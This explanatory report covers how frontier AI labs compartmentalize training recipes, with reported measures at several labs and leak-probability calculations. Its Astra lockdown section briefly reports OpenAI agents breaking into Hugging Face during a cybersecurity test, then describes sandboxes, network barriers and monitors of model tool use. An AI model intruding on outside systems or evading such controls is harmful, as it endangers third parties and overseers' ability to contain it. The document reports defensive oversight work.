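# Compartmentalization and Need-to-Know Practices Inside Frontier AI Labs

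## What the secrets are and why they are hard to contain

Compartmentalization means dividing sensitive information into parts and showing each person only the parts their work requires. Governments use it for classified material. Frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, also have secrets to protect. They hold techniques that make models cheaper to train or better at their work, and a competitor or foreign government that obtained them could save years of research. These techniques are hard to contain because the developers' own staff need them every day.

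A large language model is stored in computer files as a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a developer starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step, across trillions of fragments of text, until the model predicts the next fragment well. Post-training adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions, writes working code or uses tools. Running the finished model is called inference. At each stage the developer has to choose among designs, data and settings, and finding good choices is expensive. The full combination used for a model is called its training recipe.

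### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, gives the fullest account of what there is to protect. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition covers both an idea and the engineering that makes it work, but excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. It sorts insights by whether they benefit pretraining, post-training or inference. Closed labs do not publish their current secrets, so the examples here are techniques that other developers have published.

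One example from pretraining is the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into small changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight separately, whereas Muon evens out the change across a whole grid of weights at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used Muon on most parts of a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the complete algorithm in nine lines of pseudocode.

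For the same model's post-training, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, first on curated examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It then trained one model to imitate the experts, combining their skills in a single set of weights.

Speculative decoding is a well-known inference technique in which a small, fast model predicts the next several words and the large model checks them. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has since found a way to do without the small model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes add-ons to the main model that make it produce text up to 2.2 times faster.

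Such gains accumulate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year from better algorithms alone.

### Why weights are easier to guard

The largest K2-Horizon model is 758 gigabytes, at about two bytes per weight. Kimi-K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would take up about 5.6 terabytes at the same rate, though storing the weights at lower precision would shrink that. Nobody could memorize a file that large, and a security team has a fair chance of noticing someone copying it. RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) noted that most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. A company can keep the weights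 on a few servers and let staff work through an interface that resists copying.

That study focused on weights partly because the alternatives looked harder to protect. A model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training, contains far less information than the weights, so an engineer can leave with it memorized. Many more people also need the details, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers making the model run faster.

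Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight has to be built into a model first but can be applied to each new generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. They would still have needed computing power, data and capable engineers, so a stolen technique is worth most to another large developer or a state, though a poorer thief might sell it to one.

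### What makes an insight hard to protect

Some valuable secrets are hard to contain partly because they are so small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He was asking for government help against industrial espionage and named no such secret, but the figure is plausible. *Muon* (2025) reports experiments in which Muon, a training algorithm that fits on an index card, reached any given level of error with 48 to 52 percent of the computation required by AdamW, another training algorithm. RAND's 2024 study cited a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Halving the computation for a run of that size would save close to $100 million.

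The nine lines of pseudocode contain the idea, but turning it into a saving takes a good deal of engineering. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers by training time on two language models, and AdamW did better; the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. That benchmark did not cover large-scale training, for which DeepSeek built its own efficient implementation. An outsider who stole only the pseudocode would have to redo that engineering, which a well-staffed competitor probably could.

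An insight's size does not determine how many people need to know it. A small team can keep some techniques to itself, but many are useful only once engineers and operations staff across the company apply them, and any of those people could leak them. A thief also needs different methods depending on whether the insight is in source code, a document or somebody's head.

Internal restrictions cannot hide an insight that users can see in a product once it is on sale. Anyone who used an early reasoning model, for example, could see the general idea, which was to have the model work through a problem at length before answering. Secrecy inside the company can do much more to protect a subtle training trick, which may leave no sign in the product.

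An insight's shelf life is how long it remains an advantage before something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this ranges from weeks to years. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning, which roughly indicates how long a general lead lasts but not how long any one technique stays valuable. Once a technique is public, other developers can adopt it quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that applies the Muon optimizer separately to each of the model's attention heads, the units that relate one part of a text to another, and cites work on two other models, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, as confirming the benefit. Yet the K2-Horizon team trained all six of its models with AdamW, although the Muon papers were public. Teams do not always use the insights available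 to them, so a defender cannot easily predict which secrets a thief would use.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. For example, the attention mechanism behind almost all current language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### Where one recipe ends up

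K2-Horizon shows where the parts of a training recipe are stored, because its developers published everything: 17 code repositories (shared stores of code and its history), logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The repositories cover data preparation, training and testing, and no employee could leave with all of that memorized.

The recipe is much shorter in the configuration file, from which a training program reads its settings. K2's main pretraining settings for all six models fit in one table of seven rows. For the largest model, they include a batch (the text used for each adjustment of the weights) of about 34 million tokens, or word fragments, and a peak learning rate of 0.00014. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. The team chose it with a rule that fits in one sentence: the best rate is inversely proportional to the square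 root of the number of weights in use, so a model four times as large needs a rate half as high.

Once a training run starts, an experiment tracker, software that records each run's settings, code version and results, makes another copy of the configuration. Its log can be more useful to a thief than the configuration file because it also records the rejected alternatives. The K2 team, for example, first planned a batch of about 67 million tokens, close to that of an earlier DeepSeek model. It then used three small models to compare scaled-down versions of that batch with batches about half as large. The smaller batches reduced the final training error by 2.7 to 5.1 percent, with weaker and less consistent gains on text outside the training set, and the team halved its target. The configuration file holds only the final batch size, but someone with the logs would also know they could skip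 this comparison.

At a company that keeps its recipes secret, someone would probably put the result on a slide for colleagues or executives next, and from there it could easily end up in a chat message. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data at a fictional company with no compartments and wants to know how a proprietary recipe depends on that data. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to a laptop, though a short summary would have answered the question. An intruder could now get the recipe by compromising that laptop or any one of the accounts in the channel. Security specialists call the amount exposed by a single compromise its blast radius.

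Everyone who read the message may also remember the insight. An employer can delete the message and wipe the laptop, but an employee who leaves for a competitor still knows the recipe. The same insight exists in many forms at once, so restricting access to the repository does not protect the copy on a slide. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match each type of insight with its own safeguard.

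### The vocabulary of access

Need-to-know is the rule that a person receives sensitive information only if their work requires it, however curious or trustworthy they are. Under the US government definition in NIST's *need-to-know* glossary entry, an authorized holder of the information decides whether someone needs it.

A compartment is a defined body of sensitive information with its own list of people who may see it. Reading someone in means formally admitting them to the compartment. In the American government, a security clearance makes a person eligible for classified material, but ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, explains that it does not by itself give access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for material under special access controls. Similarly, a job at an AI lab does not by itself entitle anyone to see the lab's training recipes.

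Least privilege means giving each account only the access its current task requires. Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* glossary entry describes it as the same idea as need-to-know, except that need-to-know generally applies to people and least privilege to computer processes. AI labs need both because training jobs and coding assistants have their own access. A researcher outside a compartment might obtain its contents by asking an assistant that can search all of the company's code.

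An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access who could leak or steal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count any transfer to an unauthorized party as theft or leakage, whatever access the person had. Insiders also give information away without meaning harm, in conference talks and casual conversation.

### Attackers and security levels

How strict a lab's restrictions need to be depends on whom it wants to keep out. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, so an untargeted attack by a skilled hacking group counts as OC2. For each class, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight security level, ISL1 to ISL5, that should withstand attacks of that class.

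| Attack class | People and time | Budget up to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | ISL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | ISL2: likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but far more access | $1 million | ISL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
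| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state support | $10 million | ISL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | ISL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The levels are cumulative, and each assumes that the weights are also suitably protected, because a thief can work out some of the techniques behind them. A lab may still choose different levels for its weights and its insights. If it thinks the weights are the more likely target, it could protect them at the fourth level, against states, and its insights only at the second, against opportunists.

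Insiders fit awkwardly in the third class. A disgruntled senior researcher has no hacking infrastructure and little money, but may already have access to the recipe. RAND groups such people with criminal syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same, though the measures overlap only partly. As a result, a lab at ISL1 or ISL2 may be well run by ordinary corporate standards and still have no assurance against its own staff. That assurance begins at ISL3, where compartments first become formal and technical controls enforce them.

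## What AI companies have reported doing since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their internal restrictions on the record. Most of what outsiders know about other developers comes from journalists, especially at the Financial Times, whose sources were usually anonymous. Companies choose which measures to confirm, and an anonymous employee may know only one team's rules, so it matters who described each measure and when.

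### Anthropic's compute multipliers

In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had compartmentalized its technical secrets. The host had asked how it had kept the design of its Claude models from leaking. Amodei said that Anthropic had found architectural innovations that made training more efficient, and that it told people about each one only if they needed to know. Staff called these innovations "compute multipliers" because using one has the same effect as having more computing power.

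Each technique was therefore its own compartment. Amodei said that very few people could leak all of the secrets, while a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. Some of Anthropic's secrets were as short as a one-line equation, and others were more complicated. He thought the best protection was to limit the number of people who knew them. If all 1,000 people at a company knew every secret, he said, he could guarantee that the company had both a leaker and a spy.

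Anthropic was much smaller than that at the time and had introduced the measures only in the preceding few months. Amodei claimed only that they made a leak harder. He was more pessimistic about the weights, saying that a state would succeed in stealing them if it made doing so its top priority.

Amodei declined to explain how Anthropic enforced the rule, because the details could help an adversary get around it. The company may have restricted access to each technique's code and experiment logs, or it may have relied mainly on staff not talking to one another. Only the access restrictions would come close to meeting RAND's third security level, the first meant to stop insiders.

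Anthropic's responsible scaling policy also commits it to stricter security as its models become more dangerous. When Amodei outlined the policy at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's models were at the policy's second level and approaching the third. At the third level, a model could help an unskilled person do work towards chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take a PhD, and the company has to add security restrictions to prevent theft of the model.

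As Amodei described the policy, a model's danger determines how much security it requires. A compute multiplier could save $100 million without making any model more dangerous in this sense, so the policy gives a clearer reason to protect the weights than to protect the techniques used to produce them. However, when Amodei discussed the theft of algorithmic secrets, he mentioned the policy's improving security measures and said that thieves might already be succeeding.

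Anthropic's more recent statements are broader. The company told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to a November 2026 article summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff.

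In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it listed its shares, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic fears, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but it does not establish how much a new employee can see.

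Anthropic does not seem to apply the same secrecy to its business. Amodei has said he can be completely candid with employees about the company's direction and its problems (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, also received employee-level access to internal systems in October 2026. If Anthropic still follows the 2023 rule, that access might not include any compute multipliers, because an ordinary employee would not know most of them.

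### Tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known restriction is tenting, which limits a project's details to staff the company has cleared to know them. The Financial Times described it in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the story, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), tenting restricted the sharing of code, data and even conversations between teams.

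One of the tented projects was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a slightly different rule, under which colleagues needed clearance to discuss o1 with the people working on it. Both versions covered speech as well as files. This was sensible because an employee could have explained o1's general idea in a short conversation before its release made the idea visible to users.

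One person told the Financial Times that tenting at OpenAI initially gave employees access to everything or nothing, which some staff found hard to work with. The same person said the company later began giving employees access to only the parts they needed.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had a "deny-by-default" policy for internet connections, which blocks every connection that nobody has approved. Most office networks allow connections by default. OpenAI's policy would stop an employee from uploading a configuration file to a personal storage account, but not from photographing the screen.

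The retellings differ on how isolated the machines were. McKay describes computers that never connect to the internet, and SiliconANGLE says that OpenAI physically isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. The Decoder says that systems stay offline until a connection is explicitly approved, in order to protect model weights. OpenAI probably did both, keeping its most sensitive technology entirely offline and allowing approved connections for a wider set of systems.

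Employees also had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain areas, and OpenAI tightened entry to its data centers. Fingerprint scanners verify identity, but someone still has to decide who needs access. For a tented project, the list of people read in records that decision.

McKay reports that the changes began in the summer of 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that they sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek did not comment.

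Tenting would not have prevented distillation, which requires only a model's answers to users. It protects against employees and spies, and OpenAI had not accused DeepSeek of using either. The episode may still have persuaded executives to take theft in general more seriously. A person close to the security team said it had made the company "much more rigorous". OpenAI denied that it was responding to a particular breach. In City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, a spokesperson says that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy, but neither confirms nor denies tenting.

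These five outlets all drew on one Financial Times story, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same month, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had worked on OpenAI's coding product Codex, gave a separate account of the company under his own name after he left. Citing his account, Gizmodo reports that OpenAI kept information in different Slack workspaces with layered permissions. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* reports that the company guarded its revenue and spending figures closely, and that the press regularly broke news OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff. French-Owen's account lends some support to the general picture of a compartmentalized company, but these examples concern money and announcements, not training methods.

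OpenAI said in November 2026 that it held much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It was responding to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), in which five people familiar with the company said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, because most of the code was in a single repository. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

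The two accounts are compatible. A company can put a few important projects in tents and leave the rest of its code open to every engineer, and o1 may have been much better protected than the average project. OpenAI also seems to have thought its security needed more work. One source told AsiaOne that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

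A court filing from October 2026 suggests another gap. US agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The filing alleges that he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The documents were not technical, but if the allegation is true, the tool gave him access to material he had no obvious need for.

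By November 2026 OpenAI was also using its office layout to keep people apart. The Financial Times article that Constantin summarizes describes "tented spaces" behind turnstiles, and private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The newspaper cited a person familiar with the company's plans. OpenAI again gave only a general statement, calling the protection of its technology, data and people a matter of national importance.

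OpenAI has brought in people with security experience. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became its head of corporate security in August 2025. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the company also fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information.

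### The Astra lockdown

In August 2026 OpenAI imposed a different set of internal restrictions, mainly to contain Astra, a model it had not yet released. Tests had shown a large improvement in Astra's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

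OpenAI announced isolated testing environments for its more capable models, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption and protection for weights, and additional monitoring. Code would run in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Some restrictions were already in place because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each computing job or service to decide whether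 it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

The longer-lasting changes fell into a few groups:

- Any workload that executes code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox.
- Network barriers separate riskier workloads from the internet, so that an intruder who takes over one workload does not automatically reach the internet or other internal networks. This reduces the blast radius of a single compromise.
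- OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds all the time, whether or not its current task requires them. This is least privilege applied to a research cluster.
- Automated monitors check what models do with their tools and, where available, the reasoning behind it. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they should pause the activity.

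Workloads involving Astra or other cyber models had to meet the strictest standard, and many Astra workloads were still waiting on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It restarted its large paused training run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

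OpenAI has described the Astra lockdown in far more detail than tenting, but the two have different purposes. The lockdown restricts what a model and its workloads can reach. OpenAI's three statements include no limit on how many employees may know Astra's training recipe, and an engineer who lost access to part of the research cluster could still remember the training settings.

Some of the same controls make theft harder. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can steal less if the account has fewer standing privileges, and blocking a connection keeps a stolen recipe from leaving just as it does a model. In the lockdown, OpenAI considered the risk serious enough to halt valuable research until each workload met a written standard. It has not described doing anything comparable to protect an algorithmic insight.

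### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's best-documented restriction is on what its researchers may publish. For most of its history the lab published its research openly, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this had changed. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to obtain several approvals before publishing.

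ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked papers containing sensitive information about its Gemini models, and also papers that made Gemini look bad compared with competitors. It also reports that DeepMind has acknowledged that its publication policy changed. An unflattering comparison doesn't necessarily reveal any technique, so DeepMind seems to have used the same review to protect its reputation. The number of papers it holds back would therefore be a poor measure of how carefully it protects its secrets.

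A six-month embargo could cover the whole lead that DeepSeek estimated the best closed models had over V4. A technique that stays valuable for years would get less protection, unless DeepMind withheld the paper altogether.

A publication rule limits what a lab discloses in papers, but it does not create compartments inside the lab. A researcher whose paper is under embargo can still present the result to hundreds of colleagues, any of whom can take it to another company. The limit on papers is probably still important, because a paper explains a technique clearly to every competitor at once. The reports about publication do not cover who inside Google can read Gemini's code.

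Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets. A company has more to lose from an unreviewed report when the evaluator has seen more of its internal systems.

### Meta, DeepSeek and other developers

Meta has given its Superintelligence Lab, the group that builds its most advanced models, a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit, according to the Financial Times article that Constantin summarizes, which again cites a person familiar with the plans. If this is accurate, Meta applies the need-to-know rule quite strictly to the building, since rank alone does not grant entry. A closed building makes it harder to overhear a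 conversation or read a whiteboard, but it does not prevent someone elsewhere in the company from opening a file. Meta's rules for code and documents could be much looser or just as strict.

The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek employees have to surrender their passports and can no longer travel freely outside China, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the reports about OpenAI. Holding passports would make it harder for foreign companies and governments to reach people who know DeepSeek's secrets, but it would not reduce the number of people who know them. Because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, the restriction would mainly protect what it has chosen not to publish, such as failed experiments and engineering experience.

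No equally specific information has become public about compartmentalization at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or at Safe Superintelligence, the startup co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

### Confirmed and reported measures

The table lists a measure as confirmed only if the company or one of its executives described it publicly or to a journalist. An account from a named former employee is stronger evidence than one from an anonymous source, but it isn't a statement from the company.

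| Company | Confirmed by the company | Reported by others only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only staff who need a compute multiplier learn of it (chief executive, 2023). Personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (statement to the press, November 2026). | Recruits from US intelligence in "internal risk" roles (press, November 2026). |
| OpenAI | Isolated environments, restricted network access and fewer standing privileges for research workloads (company posts, August 2026). Separate, restricted repositories for much of its most sensitive work (statement to the press, November 2026). | Tenting, including for o1; fingerprint scans; offline systems; deny-by-default internet access (anonymous sources, July 2025). Slack workspaces with layered permissions (named former employee, July 2025). Tented spaces and turnstiles (anonymous source, November 2026). |
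| Google DeepMind | A change in publication policy (response to press reports, 2025). | Six-month embargoes, several rounds of approval and blocked papers (current and former scientists, April 2025). |
| Meta | None known. | A closed building for the Superintelligence Lab (anonymous source, November 2026). |
| DeepSeek | None known. | Surrendered passports and limits on foreign travel (press, 2025). |

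An empty cell is weak evidence that a company has no compartments. In 2023, Amodei gave one reason for staying silent, that describing a defense can help someone defeat it, and this applies equally to a lab with excellent controls. The entries also depend on press coverage. OpenAI has more than Meta partly because more of its current and former staff have described it to reporters, and there might be no such accounts of a company whose compartments worked perfectly.

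Outsiders cannot distinguish a lab that keeps quiet about strict controls from one that has none, so an investor or a government that needs to know has to ask the lab for evidence. Even a confirmed measure may be out of date. Anthropic's one specific description of its compartments dates from 2023, when the company was far smaller. The phrase it used in November 2026, "access controls", could mean almost anything from a password to a separate network.

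## How many people know a training recipe, and whether they can keep it secret

Compartments reduce the number of people who know a secret, so their value depends on how many people know it now and how likely each is to leak it. No frontier lab seems to have published either figure. Outsiders can only estimate them roughly, but a lab's own security team can count most of the people who know the secret.

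### Counting the holders

A holder of a training recipe is anyone who could pass it on. The people who wrote the recipe are the easiest to identify, because a code repository records who changed each file. They are usually few, but they know the most, including which alternatives the team tried and rejected.

Many more people can open a training recipe than know it. To count them, a security team has to list every account that can read the code, the experiment logs or the documents, including administrators' and contractors' accounts. Most of these people have probably never looked at the recipe, but they still count because any of them could, and so could an intruder who took over one of their accounts.

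Nobody has a complete list of the people who have heard a training recipe in a meeting or over lunch. Meeting invitations and chat memberships give a minimum number. The count should also include former employees.

People often belong to more than one of these groups, so the team has to merge the names into one list. Suppose 12 engineers wrote a method for filtering training data, 300 people (including all 12) can open its code, another 20 saw a presentation about it, and five others who knew it have left the lab. The method then has 325 holders, though perhaps only the 12 could rebuild it from memory.

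A training recipe has many such parts, and the team needs a list of the people who know each one. Anyone on every list knows the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalization as a way to reduce both the number of places where insights are stored and the number of people with complete knowledge.

### Published estimates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known estimates in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that thousands of people across the leading labs had access to the most important secrets. He thought that probably only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more would need the general idea.

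Aschenbrenner's estimate of thousands covers all the important secrets of several companies, and his estimate of dozens covers a single technique at one company, so they don't show that a lab could cut its list from thousands to dozens. A lab with 20 important techniques might still need several hundred people who each know at least one of them. Aschenbrenner gave no method for either estimate, but he had worked at one of the labs.

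OpenAI's published credits for its reasoning model o1 fit the smaller figure. They name 21 foundational contributors to the reasoning research and seven leaders, and list the core contributors separately. These 28 probably include most of the people who understood the central idea early on. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, left for Safe Superintelligence.

Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining for GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, thought that five to ten people could now rebuild GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He said OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, which is similar in ability to GPT-4, with a much smaller team by reusing work from the GPT-4.5 project.

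Those five to ten people would depend on software and data that many others had prepared, and they could run much of it without knowing how it worked. Paino's estimate is therefore not a count of the people who know the GPT-4 recipe, but it suggests that a thief who obtained the recipe and the supporting software would not need a large team to use them.

### What contributor lists can show

Technical reports on new models usually name the people who worked on each model. These lists are a poor measure of how many people know the whole recipe, but they show how much the work on different parts overlaps.

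*K2-Horizon* credits 11 people with pretraining data, 30 with post-training data, and 17 with data for mid-training, a stage between the two. The three lists overlap and contain only 35 different people. Seven worked on all three stages, and 14 of the 17 people on mid-training data also worked on post-training data. A lab that wanted a separate compartment for each stage would have to reorganize such a team or admit most of the mid-training group to two compartments.

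In a smaller project, one person may know nearly everything about the training recipe. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits 17 people with a Japanese model. One of them appears under all ten technical headings, from infrastructure to evaluation, and is the only person listed for post-training methods.

Some contributors may know very little of the recipe. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors to a South Korean model, including three under business and compliance who probably had no reason to learn the training settings. It also marks five people, or 12 percent, whose affiliation had changed since they did the work. Some may have moved to a related organization, but all five took what they knew with them.

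At Google the lists are much longer. *Gemini 2.5* (Google, 2025) has 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica count quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The report covers at least four models, so many of these people may have worked on only one. Readers can't tell who was most important from the order of the names, because the initials of the first 43 spell out a hidden message. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which covers another Google model, lists contributors alphabetically, without their roles.

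A contributor list can also be too short, since it may leave out an administrator who can open every file, an executive who saw the slides or an engineer who heard about the method from a friend. Companies compile these lists to give credit, so even an accurate one would not show who has access.

### The arithmetic of a shared secret

A simple calculation shows how the number of holders affects the risk. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same chance, p, of leaking it in any given year, regardless of what the others do. A leak could be a sale to a spy, a careless remark or a stolen laptop. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. For it to survive t years among n people, each of them has to keep it every year, and the chance of that is:

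(1 − p)^(nt)

If each person who knows a training recipe has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, a recipe known to 50 people has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret for two years (0.999^100), and one known to 1,000 people has about a 14 percent chance (0.999^2000). The 0.1 percent rate is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the true rate for lab employees.

If a lab divides the recipe into five parts and gives each part to a different group of 200 people, there are still 1,000 people who could leak something, so the chance that at least one part leaks stays at 86 percent. But each part has only a 33 percent chance of leaking, and the chance that all five leak is 0.33^5, or about 0.4 percent.

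This large improvement disappears if even a fairly small group knows the whole recipe. If 50 people know all five parts, the chance that the whole recipe leaks is at least 9.5 percent, because any one of them could leak it alone.

| Who knows the recipe (illustration: p = 0.1%, two years) | Chance that something leaks | Chance that the whole recipe leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people know all of it | 9.5% | 9.5% |
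| 1,000 people know all of it | 86% | 86% |
| Five parts, each with 200 different holders | 86% | 0.4% |
| Five parts, each with 200 holders, 50 of whom hold all five | 80% | 9.6% |

A lab that wants to protect the whole recipe should therefore start with the people who know all of it. Cutting 100 people's access to one part would help much less than finding 40 senior people who could work without one of the five parts. If only seven people knew the whole recipe, the same number as worked on all three stages of K2-Horizon's data, the chance that one of them would leak it within two years would be about 1.4 percent. Anthropic's compartments, as Amodei described them, also left very few people with full knowledge.

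The calculation also suggests why a growing company cannot keep its old secrecy practices. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Amodei compared Anthropic's security with that of a typical 150-person company. *Two Anthropics*, by the commentator Dubach, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 2,500 in late 2025. If every employee knew a secret, the chance of it staying secret for two years would be 74 percent with 150 employees and less than 1 percent with 2,500.

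Time matters as much as headcount, because the formula multiplies them. A secret that 1,000 people know has a 61 percent chance of lasting six months. If a technique will be obsolete by then, a lab may reasonably decide to share it widely and get more use out of it.

### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The 0.4 percent figure depends heavily on leaks being independent. One compromised administrator account, or a competitor hiring a whole team, might expose all five parts at once. If the chance of such an event within the two years were 2 percent, the chance of losing the whole recipe would rise from 0.4 to about 2.4 percent. Restricting each part to a separate list of people therefore provides much less protection if one account can open all five.

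People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 holders each have a 5 percent yearly chance of leaking and the rest each have a 0.05 percent chance. The average is still about 0.1 percent, and the chance that the secret lasts two years hardly changes, at 13 percent. Removing those ten people would raise it to 37 percent, while removing 500 of the others would raise it only to 22 percent. An employer usually can't tell in advance who the ten are, but cutting the list lowers the risk even without knowing.

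A capable attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, would prefer to target the 50 people who know everything rather than choose at random, and published credits could help it find them. If the extra attention raised each person's yearly risk to 1 percent, the chance of losing the whole recipe within two years would be at least 63 percent. A short list is still better than a long one because it gives the attacker fewer people to choose from, but a lab that shortens its list should spend some of what it saves on protecting the people who remain.

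How much splitting the recipe helps also depends on whether one part is useful without the others. A compute multiplier that works in any model is valuable on its own, so for such a secret the 86 percent chance that at least one part leaks matters more than the 0.4 percent chance that all five do. Splitting still helps, because a typical leak reveals less. In the illustration, a lab would expect to lose 4.3 of the five parts if all 1,000 people knew everything, but only 1.6 if each person knew one part.

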